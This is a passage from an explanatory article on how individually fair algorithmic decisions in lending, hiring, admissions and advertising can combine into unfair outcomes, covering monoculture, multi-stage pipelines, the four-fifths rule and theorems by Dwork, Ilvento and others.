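# Harms that arise when individually acceptable AI decisions combine

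## What does it mean for acceptable decisions to add up to a harm?

Software now helps decide which job applications a recruiter reads, who gets a loan and which advertisements a person sees. Regulators, companies and researchers mostly test these decision procedures one at a time, but people face many of them. A job seeker applies to many employers and a borrower to several banks. They usually care about the combined result, which is whether they get at least one job or loan. Every procedure can pass a reasonable test even when few people would defend the combined result. Computer scientists, economists and philosophers have studied such cases in lending, hiring, college admissions and advertising, and the same question arises for teams of AI agents.

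Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of creditworthy applicants, and a creditworthy person applies to all ten. If the lenders' mistakes are statistically independent, the chance that all ten refuse this person is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten lenders instead use the same model, an applicant it misjudges is refused everywhere, so the chance is one in ten. Among a million creditworthy applicants, the shared model would leave about 100,000 without an offer, while independent lenders would almost certainly leave none.

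An auditor who counts wrongful refusals at each lender will correctly find a rate of 10 percent at every one, in both cases. This is a separate rate, meaning how often one lender errs. The two cases differ in the joint outcome, which is the pattern of all the decisions that one person receives. Separate rates do not determine the joint outcome, since they would be the same even if each lender wrongly refused a different tenth of the applicants.

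| How the lenders' errors relate | Wrongful refusals at each lender | Applicants with no offer | Applicants with ten offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | about 35% |
| Identical (one shared model) | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Never overlapping | 10% | none | none |

In every row of the table, applicants receive an average of exactly one wrongful refusal. The shared model therefore produces the same number of mistakes but concentrates them on the same people, while everyone else receives none.

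Between these extremes the answer depends on how strongly the errors correlate. For two lenders, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025), in *Fairness under Competition*, derive the chance that both refuse a creditworthy applicant:

P(both refuse) = β₁β₂ + ρσ₁σ₂

Here β₁ and β₂ are the two lenders' rates of wrongful refusal, each σ is the standard deviation √(β(1 − β)), and ρ is the correlation between the two lenders' decisions on creditworthy people. With both rates at 10 percent, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The share of creditworthy applicants refused by both lenders is then 1 percent if their decisions are uncorrelated, 5.5 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and 10 percent if their decisions are identical. Auditing one lender gives its β, but calculating ρ requires both lenders' decisions about the same people.

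Systemic rejection occurs when every decision maker a person applied to refuses them. Some of it happens by chance, and more of it when the decision makers are careless. If ten lenders each wrongly and independently refused half of all creditworthy applicants, about one in a thousand of those applicants would be refused by all ten. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the observed rate of systemic rejection by the independence baseline, the rate expected if the decisions were statistically independent, which is the product of the separate refusal rates. A ratio of 1 means that systemic rejection is as common as chance predicts, and a higher ratio means that refusals cluster on the same people. The ratio needs to be read alongside the observed rate. If the ten lenders shared one model, the ratio would be about 500, which shows how far the market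 is from chance but very little about how many people have no loan.

The shared-model case is called "algorithmic monoculture." *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term for many decision makers all relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) widened it to include algorithms that are merely similar, for instance because developers trained them on the same data. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) uses "polyculture" for the opposite case, in which different decisions come from different algorithms.

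Individually acceptable decisions can add up to a harm without any software. Bommasani and colleagues point out that human hiring managers have often agreed about whom to turn away, partly because firms want similar things and partly because managers share biases. But firms' needs and managers' tastes also differ, so an applicant rejected by one firm has a fair chance at the next. Sharing a model can remove much of this variation. How much it removes depends on whether the vendor adapts the model for each client and whether clients weigh its recommendations against other information.

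### Three conditions

A component is one decision procedure in a larger arrangement, such as a bank's model, a résumé screen or a single AI agent. The system-level outcome is what a person or group ends up with after all the relevant decisions. A harm of composition exists when three things are true together:

1. Each component meets the standard that applies to it.
2. The system-level outcome breaks a standard that someone has stated for it.
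3. No component has a hidden fault that explains the result.

Suppose a regulator lets each lender wrongly refuse up to 10 percent of creditworthy applicants, but also requires that no more than one creditworthy applicant in a thousand be left without any offer. Ten lenders that each refuse 10 percent satisfy both rules if their errors are independent. If they all use the same model, they still satisfy the first rule, but they refuse the same people, so 10 percent of creditworthy applicants get no offer, which is a hundred times the limit.

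The second condition matters because it is sometimes right for every decision-maker to refuse the same person. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of people who have not passed the bar exam, who should expect every law firm to reject them for a lawyer's job. Without a stated standard for the whole system, any regrettable pattern would count as a harm of composition. But such standards are rarer than standards for components. Bommasani and colleagues also note that almost all measures of fairness or robustness apply to a single model. A critic who alleges a harm of composition therefore often has to propose and defend a system-level standard too.

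The third condition rules out ordinary defects. Suppose the shared lending model misreads one payroll company's records and scores all that company's customers as having no income. Each lender's rate of wrongful refusal might still be 10 percent, but an investigator who looked closely at a single lender's refusals would find the bug, and repairing the model would end the harm. This is an undetected component fault, made worse because lenders share the model. If the wrongful refusals instead fall on people near the borderline, whom the available data cannot distinguish from bad risks, even a thorough investigator would find nothing to repair by inspecting one lender. The two cases are not always easy to separate, because a determined investigator can usually find something the refused people have in common, and whether it counts as a fault depends on how demanding the component's standard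 was.

Pooled data can appear to show a harm of composition where there is none. Suppose one employer accepts 60 percent of all applicants and another accepts 20 percent, and neither treats any group differently. If 400 white and 100 Black applicants go to the first employer, and 100 white and 400 Black applicants go to the second, the combined acceptance rates are 52 percent for white applicants and 28 percent for Black applicants. The gap comes from who applied where. That may well be a social problem, but the employers' decisions did not interact to produce it, since no one faced both employers. Pooling can also hide a group's disadvantage in one position if another position favours that group. This is why Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, calculate group differences separately for each position, in line with US guidelines that assess discrimination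 job by job.

### Three tests of fairness

Whether a component or a whole system is acceptable depends on the test. Three tests recur in research on combined decisions.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, sets a threshold of four-fifths, or 0.8, in its 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio above 0.8 can also count if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and one below 0.8 may not count if it is based on small numbers.

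For that reason, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues count a gap as adverse impact only if it is also statistically significant. They divide the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error and require a result of at least 1.96, which chance alone would reach about one time in twenty. The employer above scores 2.1, so the gap counts. With the same two rates but only 40 men and 40 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the score would fall to 1.3, too low for the gap to count.

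The four-fifths rule may not survive in federal regulation. In a June 9, 2026 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines containing it are unlawful and unconstitutional. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The ratio itself is also used outside the guidelines, in research and in New York City's rules on hiring software.

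Equal opportunity requires only that deserving applicants have the same acceptance rate in each group. Suppose a lender has 400 applicants from group A, of whom 200 are creditworthy, and 200 from group B, of whom 50 are creditworthy. If it makes offers to 180 of the creditworthy applicants in A, 45 of those in B, and nobody else, both rates are 90 percent and the lender meets the requirement. If only 40 of the 50 in B received offers, their rate would be 80 percent and the lender would miss equality by 10 percentage points.

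The same lender fails the four-fifths rule badly, because it accepts 45 percent of all applicants from A and 22.5 percent from B, an impact ratio of 0.5. So a claim that every component is fair means little until the speaker names the fairness test.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. In the version used in *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018), the gap between two people's chances of acceptance must be no larger than the difference between them for the task at hand, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If two students' qualifications differ by 0.05, a college may admit them with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.66, but not 0.70 and 0.60. Equal opportunity can be checked by counting once someone has decided who is deserving, but this test needs an agreed measure of similarity, which people can disagree about. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025)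 instead calls an algorithm individually fair if its output stays the same for two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex.

### What an audit of one component covers

A component audit tests one decision procedure without regard to the other decisions that the same people face. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a typical one. Under the law, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection implements through its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within one year of its use and information about the audit is public. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the auditor must have had no part in developing or using the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by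 race or ethnicity, by sex, and by the two combined.

Each of these figures describes one tool. If four employers' tools reject the same applicant, each of the four audits counts one rejection, and none of the required calculations links them. Better auditors could not easily fix this, because few people have the data. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues observe that a study inside one employer cannot show whether rejection at one firm predicts rejection at another, because it cannot follow applicants between firms.

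The word "system" can mislead here. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) sorts harms into model, system and society levels, where the system level covers a model together with the people and the organisation that use it. An audit at that level would be broader than a test of the model's outputs, but it would still cover only one organisation, such as a single bank.

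An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, writing code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Alignment here means that the agent's behaviour agrees with the standard that applies to it, which is usually a written specification published by its developer rather than a numerical rate. Evaluators place the agent in test scenarios and count how often its behaviour departs from the specification. Testing one agent alone is a component audit, like measuring a lender's error rate, and it doesn't measure the harm that can arise when acceptable decisions combine.

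### How decisions combine

Decisions combine in stages when a person has to pass each one, as when a job applicant must get through a résumé screen and then an interview. If a group's impact ratio is 0.85 at both stages, each stage passes the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.8. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which fails the rule.

In parallel combinations, a person needs only one yes, as with the ten lenders or a student who wants a place at a college and has little preference about which one. Dwork and Ilvento, who proved that separately fair decisions need not form a fair system, note that real cases often mix the two patterns, as when the student needs at least one college to offer both admission and enough financial aid.

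Other decisions compete for a single place. An employer and a grocery delivery service may both want to show an advertisement to the same person on a website with one slot, so the higher bidder's ad appears and the other doesn't. Similarly, a company that gives the job to the third person it interviews never considers the fourth, and people with friends at the company tend to hear about openings first.

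Combination across attributes differs from the other kinds because there may be only one decision procedure. Here an auditor adds up assurances that the procedure is fair by race and fair by sex, but together these may not show that it is fair to Black women.

Decisions also combine over time. A borrower who repays a first loan has a better record when applying for a second, so an early refusal can lower a person's chances for years, even if every later lender judges that person's record correctly.

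Finally, AI agents combine in multi-agent systems, where they send each other messages or divide a task. Suppose one agent writes a program and has instructions to leave testing to a second. The second runs every test it receives, and a third releases any program that passes. Each agent follows its instructions, but together they release a program containing a function that nobody wrote a test for.

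## When do fair decisions fail to combine into a fair result?

### Stages in a row

When applicants have to pass several stages, a group's overall selection rate is the product of its pass rates, each measured among the people who reached that stage. Suppose a company uses a résumé screen, a written test and two interviews, and at each stage 60 percent of the remaining men and 51 percent of the remaining women pass. The impact ratio is 0.51/0.60, or 0.85, every time, so all four stages satisfy the four-fifths rule. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, the numbers fall like this:

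| After stage | Men left | Women left | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 360 | 260 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 216 | 133 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 130 | 68 | 0.52 |

If a company hires in four stages and women pass each one at 85% of the rate of men, an auditor of any single stage would find no violation of the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum ratio of 80%. But the ratios multiply across the stages, so the company hires women at about half the rate of men (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). For the whole process to satisfy the rule, four equal stages would each need a ratio of about 95%.

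A process can fail the rule even when every stage satisfies it, because the rule allows some disparity at each stage and these disparities multiply. If every stage passed men and women at exactly the same rate, the whole process would too. One stage can also offset a disparity at another. If women pass the screen at 0.7 times the men's rate and the test at 1.2 times the men's rate, the combined ratio is 0.84, so the process satisfies the rule even though the screen alone fails it.

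This holds only if auditors measure each stage among the people who reached it. Suppose a vendor instead tests two tools on the full applicant pool, and each tool passes half the men and half the women. If the same men pass both tools but women's results on the two are unrelated, half of the men get through and only a quarter of the women do. Each tool has a perfect impact ratio of 1, but the combined ratio is 0.5, which auditors can't calculate without knowing how many men and women pass both tools.

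Many organisations could not do this calculation because they don't record what happens at each stage. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, describes seven stages between receiving a vacancy and sending the employer a shortlist. One analyst chooses the keywords for searching the candidate database and later makes the final pre-selection. The agency documents neither step, so nobody can inspect those choices afterwards. It also has no feedback loop for detecting discriminatory outcomes once the employer takes over. Even when overall figures are available, they can mislead. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites an end-to-end audit in public employment where overall parity between men and women could hide gaps by age and salary level.

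Stages may also apply different standards, each reasonable for its own purpose. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, a university admits ten students with identical academic records. Two have private funding and eight need help to pay. The aid office can't afford to help everyone, so it gives all ten the same chance of a full award, say 40 percent. Both offices treat the ten alike, but two students can certainly attend and the other eight have a 40 percent chance. Whether that is unfair depends on which similarities between students should count when comparing their chances of attending. Dwork and Ilvento suggest that perhaps academic similarity should count, but neither office is responsible for making sure that academically similar students have similar chances of attending.

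Separate periods can combine badly as well. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, uses demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates for two groups, and gives a recipe for cases where small gaps in each period become a huge gap overall. With 100 applicants per period, one such case is:

| Period | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
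| First | 1 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 9 points |
| Second | 89 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 9 points |
| Both | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 80 points |

This resembles pooling the records of two employers, since no applicant faced both periods. The decision maker went from refusing nearly everyone to accepting nearly everyone, and most of group B applied in the strict period. That could be bad luck, or the decision maker may have relaxed its standards because group A had arrived. We can't tell which from the figures. If 50 people from each group had applied in each period, the combined gap would be the average of the two gaps.

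### Two tasks, one place

Individual fairness requires that two people's chances differ no more than the people themselves do for the task at hand. Decisions that are fair for each task can combine into an unfair result when two tasks compete for the same person, because people who are alike for one task may be very different for the other.

Take two people who are equally suited to a job. A job advertiser bids to show each of them its ad with probability p′ = 0.5, which is perfectly fair. A grocery service is bidding for the same slot and always offers more money. It bids for one person with probability p = 0.8 and for the other with p = 0.2, which is also fair if they differ by at least 0.6 as grocery customers. The job ad appears only if the grocery service stays out and the job advertiser bids, so its probability is:

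P(job ad) = (1 − p)p′

The chance of seeing the job ad is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the likely grocery customer and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the other person. These chances differ by 0.30, even though the two people have the same claim to see the ad and the permitted gap is zero.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, and any rule for settling which task wins when both want the same person, there are classifiers that are fair separately and unfair together. A measure is non-trivial if at least some people are neither identical nor as different as possible under it. In the example, settling conflicts with a coin flip would change the chances of seeing the job ad to 0.30 and 0.45, which only halves the gap. With other numbers, the coin flip makes both tasks unfair, because each now sometimes loses to the other.

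Competition can also arise without an auction. Dwork and Ilvento describe a school that offers free breakfast at the same time as a class for a college entrance test. Hungry students will probably choose breakfast, so students who are equally suited to the class end up with different access to it. A bagged breakfast that students can take to class would solve this. They also describe how an employer that wants to hire men for a technical job could create such competition deliberately. It could heavily advertise a second job, in team management, for which it expects more women to qualify. The second ad would take the slot in which those women would have seen the first.

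To see how often such violations might arise, Dwork and Ilvento simulated 100 students who could each receive one invitation, either to a seminar or to a free pizza lunch at the same hour. They drew each student's suitability for the two events independently at random, built a fair classifier for each event, and combined the classifiers under several tie-breaking rules. An event that always won ties was unaffected. Otherwise, between 14 and 42 percent of pairs of students ended up with a larger gap than fairness allowed. The average excess was 0.03 to 0.07, but the worst pair in a simulated group was often more than 0.2 over the limit. The classifiers were tuned to favour the best-suited students as far as fairness permitted, which left little margin before a violation. The simulation shows that violations can arise in a simple set-up. It doesn't measure how common they are on a real advertising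 platform, though field studies of online ads have observed the same kind of displacement.

#### Repairs, and what they cost

Dwork and Ilvento propose a simple fix called RandomizeThenClassify. The platform first draws a task by lottery, with the same odds for everyone, and then runs only that task's classifier. If both ads in the advertising example are equally likely to be drawn, both people see the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Their probabilities of seeing the grocery ad are 0.40 and 0.10, a gap of 0.30, which is well within the permitted 0.6. The platform can run the lottery without the advertisers' help, and the advertisers don't have to coordinate or share information with each other.

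However, the lottery leaves the slot empty more often. In the original auction, the first person saw some ad with probability 0.90 and the second with 0.60. Under the lottery, these probabilities fall to 0.65 and 0.35. In the pizza simulation, the method cut the value of the invitations by about half, and raising every student's chance of acceptance by 10 percent reduced the loss to about 40 percent. A platform that earns money from each ad therefore has a reason not to adopt the method.

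Another repair deliberately makes one component look unfair. Suppose soccer try-outs come before orchestra auditions, and anyone who makes the soccer team can't join the orchestra. Two students are equally good musicians, and the orchestra would accept either with a probability of 60 percent. One is a strong soccer player who has a 50 percent chance of still being available for the orchestra, and the other has a 90 percent chance. Without the repair, their chances of joining the orchestra are 30 percent and 54 percent.

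The orchestra can correct this by considering each student with a probability equal to the lowest availability among all students divided by that student's availability. The soccer player always gets an audition, and the other student gets one with probability 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Both then have a 0.30 chance overall. But an auditor who looked only at the students who turned up would find that the orchestra accepts 60 percent of students like the soccer player and 33 percent of equally good musicians like the other student. The auditor would report a serious violation in the step that makes the system fair. A component audit can therefore raise false alarms as well as miss real problems. The correction also requires the orchestra to know how likely each student is to be available, which another organisation may not want to share, and it lowers the number of students selected unless the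 orchestra adjusts for that.

### Several chances at one thing

A student applying to several colleges mostly cares about getting into at least one. Dwork and Ilvento call a set of colleges OR-fair if that combined chance satisfies individual fairness, so the gap between two students' chances of at least one acceptance is no larger than the difference in their qualifications. If the colleges decide independently, the combined chance is:

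P(at least one acceptance) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Colleges that are each fair can still fail OR fairness, which compares students' chances of being accepted by at least one college. Suppose two identical colleges each accept one student with probability p and another with a lower probability q. If both students apply to both colleges, the gap between their chances of at least one acceptance is (p − q)(2 − p − q). This is larger than the gap at each college, p − q, whenever p + q is less than 1. In that case, if p − q is already the largest gap that fairness allows for these students, the combined result is unfair. Dwork and Ilvento use this to prove that for any non-trivial measure of similarity, some set of individually fair colleges fails OR fairness, even when every student applies to all of them.

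The excess depends on how many applications people make. In the table, two students' qualifications differ by 0.40, and every college accepts one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5.

| Applications each | Weaker student | Stronger student | Gap (limit 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.57 | above 0.99 | 0.43 |
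| 9 | 0.61 | above 0.99 | 0.39 |

With enough applications, everybody's chance approaches 1 and the gap closes again. But Dwork and Ilvento expect students to apply to perhaps five or ten colleges, which falls mostly within the range where this pair is treated unfairly. Repeated loan applications can also hurt a borrower, because many credit inquiries can lower their credit score.

An OR-fair set of colleges stays OR-fair when another fair college is added, provided that the set gives every student at least a 50 percent chance of getting in somewhere and the new college also accepts every student with at least a 50 percent chance. A difference in students' chances at the new college matters only if the others have all refused the student, which happens at most half the time. Likewise, a difference across the original set matters only if the new college refuses the student, which also happens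 at most half the time. Each of the two gaps therefore counts for at most half, so together they can't exceed the limit. Few selective colleges give every student a 50 percent chance, but the test also works on clusters of colleges. If each cluster is fair as a unit and gives every student at least a 50 percent chance of getting in somewhere, the clusters together are OR-fair.

Fair decisions can combine into an unfair result when people don't all apply to the same places. Suppose two equally good students each have a 0.5 chance at any college, but one can afford only one application fee and the other pays for two. Their chances of getting into at least one college are 0.50 and 0.75. No college caused this gap or could detect it from its own records. The 0.75 figure is correct only if the colleges decide independently, so lenders whose decisions are correlated need a different calculation.

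#### Is every divergence unfair?

Averages for groups behave differently from comparisons between individuals. Take two groups whose members have the same official qualification level. A college accepts everyone in the first group with probability 0.75. In the second group, it accepts half the members with certainty and the other half with probability 0.5, which also averages 0.75. The college therefore treats the groups equally on average. Now everyone applies to two such colleges:

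- First group: 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375
- Second group: half of 1 plus half of (1 − 0.5²) = 0.875

Dwork and Ilvento treat this divergence as a technicality. No two people have moved further apart, and the gap between the least favoured people and the first group narrowed from 0.25 before the second application to about 0.19 afterwards. The colleges could restore equal averages by treating everyone at that qualification level identically, but they would then have to ignore what they know about differences between people in the second group.

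That argument is convincing if the differences are real. If half the second group are weaker candidates, the group's mixture explains the result, and it seems odd to blame the colleges. The argument is less convincing if the college is worse at judging people in the second group, perhaps because it has little data on their schools. In that case half the group had a lower chance for no good reason, and the equal averages at one college hid this. Out of 1,000 people in each group, about 63 in the first and 125 in the second get no offer, twice as many. This gap would pass the four-fifths rule, because the second group's offer rate is 93% of the first's (0.875/0.9375). So equal group averages at each college don't guarantee equal averages overall, or show whether anyone is at fault for an unequal result.

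### A fixed number of places

So far each person's result has depended only on decisions about that person. When places are limited, that result also depends on the order in which people are considered. Suppose a bank has money for one loan and five equally good applicants. It goes down the list, approves each applicant it reaches with probability 0.5, and stops once it has made the loan. The first applicant's chance is 0.50 and the fifth's is about 0.03. Dwork and Ilvento point out that this can happen unintentionally. If loan officers work from a spreadsheet sorted by surname, applicants called Adams and Alvarez do better than those called Zhang and Zou, even if the officers never see a name.

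The remedy, called PermuteThenClassify, is to shuffle the whole list at random and then apply a fair classifier to each person in turn until the places are full. If the number of people left ever equals the number of places left, everyone remaining gets a place. This works with any individually fair classifier. For any two people, each ordering of the list is as likely as the same ordering with their positions swapped, so neither gains from the order. The procedure somewhat reduces the quality of the selection. If the classifier accepts too few people for the number of places, many places go to whoever is at the end of the list.

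Shuffling requires the full list. An employer has no fair procedure if it must answer each applicant on the spot, doesn't know how many will come and can't control their order. Suppose there are ten places. If only ten people apply, the employer has to accept all ten. But when the tenth arrives, the employer can't know whether an eleventh is coming, so it must always accept the first ten. An eleventh applicant then has no chance, however similar to the others.

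External requirements can also rule out fairness. In another case from Dwork and Ilvento, a college must fill half its places with students who can pay full tuition. Suppose it has 100 places, 50 applicants who can pay and 250 who can't, with the same spread of ability in both groups. All 50 who can pay get in. The other 250 compete for the remaining 50 places, so their average chance of admission is 20 percent. Any admissions algorithm that follows this rule will therefore give some student who can't pay a chance at least 80 percentage points lower than that of an equally able student who can.

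### Why pipelines are worse

Each stage in a simple series can judge a person by a standard that doesn't depend on who else is there. In many real processes, however, people drop out along the way, and later stages compare only those who remain. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. They show that two stages can produce unfairness of any size even though each passes its own fairness test.

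In their basic case, a company divides the applicants into possible teams and hires one team at random, with equal chances for all. It later promotes everyone if it hired one particular team, and nobody otherwise. The hiring is fair, since every applicant has the same chance of a job. The promotions are fair within any team, since all its members get the same treatment. But if two applicants are equally good and only one is on the team that would be promoted, that applicant is certain of promotion if hired, while the other will never get it.

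Ordinary policies can have a similar effect. Dwork and colleagues compare two teams of five. One has three strong members, and the other has only two people with a qualification above 0.3. One person on each team is promoted, with chances that satisfy individual fairness within the team, up to rounding. Every member of a team gets the same bonus, based on the team's average quality.

| Person | Team | Qualification | Chance of promotion | Equal team bonus |
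|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Stronger | 0.8 | 35% | 60 |
| Bob | Stronger | 0.7 | 25% | 60 |
| Frank | Weaker | 0.8 | 57% | 40 |
| George | Weaker | 0.6 | 36% | 40 |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Frank is far more likely to get promoted because he has less competition. George is less qualified than Bob but has better prospects. The bonus policy reverses the advantage, giving the weaker team less.

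Suppose the company has had trouble keeping minority staff. It places talented minority employees together so that they can support each other, and spreads talented majority employees across the other teams. The minority employees end up in Alice's position and lose promotions to people in Frank's. If the company instead makes each talented minority employee the only star on a weaker team, they gain promotions but lose money under the bonus policy. A hiring plan that is harmless under one pay policy can do damage under another, and the manager who sets pay may not know how the teams were formed.

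A malicious employer could exploit this by forming teams in which almost every minority employee has a more talented majority colleague, while keeping the average quality of the teams similar. An auditor who checked hiring chances, treatment within teams and average team quality would find nothing wrong. Dwork and colleagues add that the stated reason for a team's make-up may sound legitimate, so the auditor would struggle to establish intent.

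Testing the entire pipeline as one unit would catch much of this, but it can miss a large gap at a later stage. Suppose two candidates differ by 0.1 and each has a 10 percent chance of getting hired. Once hired, one has a 90 percent chance of promotion and the other has a 10 percent chance. Before hiring, their chances of promotion are 9 percent and 1 percent, a gap of 0.08, which fairness allows because it is smaller than the difference between them. If both are hired, the gap is 0.80. Dwork and colleagues therefore distinguish fairness over all applicants from fairness among those hired, and suggest that the second matters more when promotion comes long after hiring. Testing the whole pipeline also gives little guidance about which stage to change, and the test would have to be repeated whenever the company changed its pay policy.

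One proposal is to design the first stage to withstand a range of later policies. The hiring team then needs only a description of what later managers may do. For example, the company could promise that if one person took another's place on a team, the newcomer's score would differ from the original member's by no more than the two people differ. Under that promise, the hiring procedure PermuteThenClassify keeps the pipeline fair when measured over all applicants, up to a constant factor. Another procedure addresses fairness among those hired. It gives each candidate a fair probability, flips a coin weighted by that probability, and picks the team at random from those who succeed, starting again if there are too few. Some sets of later policies are so erratic that no hiring procedure can withstand them. Fairness in a pipeline therefore requires some agreement between stages, even if it is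 only a limit on what the later stage may do.

### Ratios instead of differences

OR fairness is difficult partly because gaps between people's chances are measured by subtraction. If every chance is small, every difference is small too, and almost anything counts as fair. Suppose two students differ by 0.05, and each of 20 selective colleges accepts one with probability 0.05 and never accepts the other. Every college is individually fair, but after 20 independent applications, the first student has a 64 percent chance of a place and the second has none.

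Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, studies a version that limits the ratio of two people's chances instead. For two people u and v whose distance is d, it requires:

P(u accepted) ≤ P(v accepted) × eᵈ

If d is about 0.095, neither person's chance may be more than 1.1 times the other's. A college that accepts one student with probability 0.05 must therefore accept the other with probability of at least about 0.045.

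Mossé proves exactly how these limits combine when the decisions are independent. For people who must pass every stage, the limits multiply, as impact ratios do, so four stages with a limit of 1.1 guarantee only that the overall ratio is at most 1.1⁴, or 1.46. If people need only one acceptance, the overall ratio never exceeds the largest limit at any single college. For example, if 20 colleges each accept one student with probability 0.055 and another with probability 0.05, the students' chances of at least one acceptance are 68 and 64 percent, a ratio of 1.06. This guarantee requires no minimum acceptance rate, unlike Dwork and Ilvento's condition.

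However, the guarantee covers acceptances and does little to limit differences in refusals. If two lenders each accept one borrower with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.90, their acceptance ratio is 1.1. But both lenders refuse the second borrower once in 100 times and the first once in 10,000. A regulator worried about systemic rejection would have to limit the ratio of refusals, and those limits multiply across lenders. With a limit of 1.1 at each of ten lenders, one person could still be 2.6 times as likely as another to be refused by all ten.

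Mossé also proposes comparing groups by the geometric mean of their members' chances, which falls when chances within a group are uneven. For the two groups that both averaged 0.75, the geometric means are 0.75 and √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71. The uneven treatment would therefore show up at the first college, before anyone applied to a second. The United Nations made a similar change to its Human Development Index in 2010, so that a good score in one area would no longer fully offset a bad one in another. One weakness of the geometric mean, which Mossé acknowledges, is that a single person with no chance makes the whole group's figure zero.

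### What the theorems assume

The results on individual fairness all require an agreed measure of how similar two people are for each task. Dwork and Ilvento assume that a complete measure exists and call the need for it the main practical barrier to using individual fairness. Where people dispute the measure, they can also dispute whether a combination is unfair. If two colleges value different things, each may be fair by its own measure, but there is no obvious measure for judging a student's overall chance of admission.

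The theorems also describe decision makers that use chance. A lender with a fixed cutoff score already violates individual fairness, because applicants just above the cutoff are certain to be approved and those just below it are certain to be rejected. Dwork and colleagues note that hard cutoffs in rankings are common in practice. The finding that fair decisions can combine into an unfair result doesn't strictly apply to such a lender, because its own decisions were never fair in this sense.

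The negative theorems prove only that some fair components combine badly, which a single constructed example is enough to show. Privacy researchers have a stronger result. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much a published output can reveal about any one person, and when several outputs each meet such a limit, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the separate losses. Fairness has no comparable general rule, because combining decisions can make it better or worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the combined loss under differential privacy as well studied, but calls the way fairness guarantees combine across AI systems "little-understood."

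Evidence from working software is more encouraging than the theorems. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, studied recommender systems, which often multiply the scores of several models to rank items. They begin with a failure. One model predicts whether a user will click on a book, and another predicts the rating after a click:

| Model | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
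|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each model ranks one non-white author first and the other last, with the two white authors between them. This gives the groups equal exposure if the top two positions count equally and the bottom two do too. Multiplying the models' scores puts both white authors on top. Wang and colleagues prove that certain conditions prevent this. For two models, it is enough that the logarithms of the scores have the same median in both groups and are distributed symmetrically around it, and that their sums are also distributed symmetrically.

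Real scores may not meet those conditions exactly, so the researchers tested several datasets and a large production recommender. They estimated how fair the whole ranking would become if engineers made each model fair separately, then retrained models to check. Making any one model fair was not enough, but making all of them fair separately achieved most of the fairness the researchers wanted from the whole system. This suggests that fair models combining into an unfair system may be less common in practice than the theorems might suggest, at least for rankings of items. The result is weaker evidence about hiring or lending, where people drop out between stages and compete for places. The operator of a recommender can also change all its models, while a college or lender cannot change the decisions of other institutions.

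## Why can a market of fair firms treat groups unequally?

A lender can correct its own model, but it usually can't see whom its rivals refuse, and a borrower's chance of getting a loan depends on all of them. Equal opportunity applies to one lender at a time. Gradwohl and colleagues extend the test to a whole market. Under their version, equal opportunity under competition, deserving members of each group must have the same chance of getting at least one offer. They measure how far a market falls short by the difference between the groups:

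gap = |P(at least one offer, for deserving people in group A) − P(at least one offer, for deserving people in group B)|

This gap can be large even when every lender satisfies equal opportunity exactly. The lenders' mistakes may coincide more often in one group than in the other, or one group may have fewer lenders to choose from.

### Mistakes that coincide in one group

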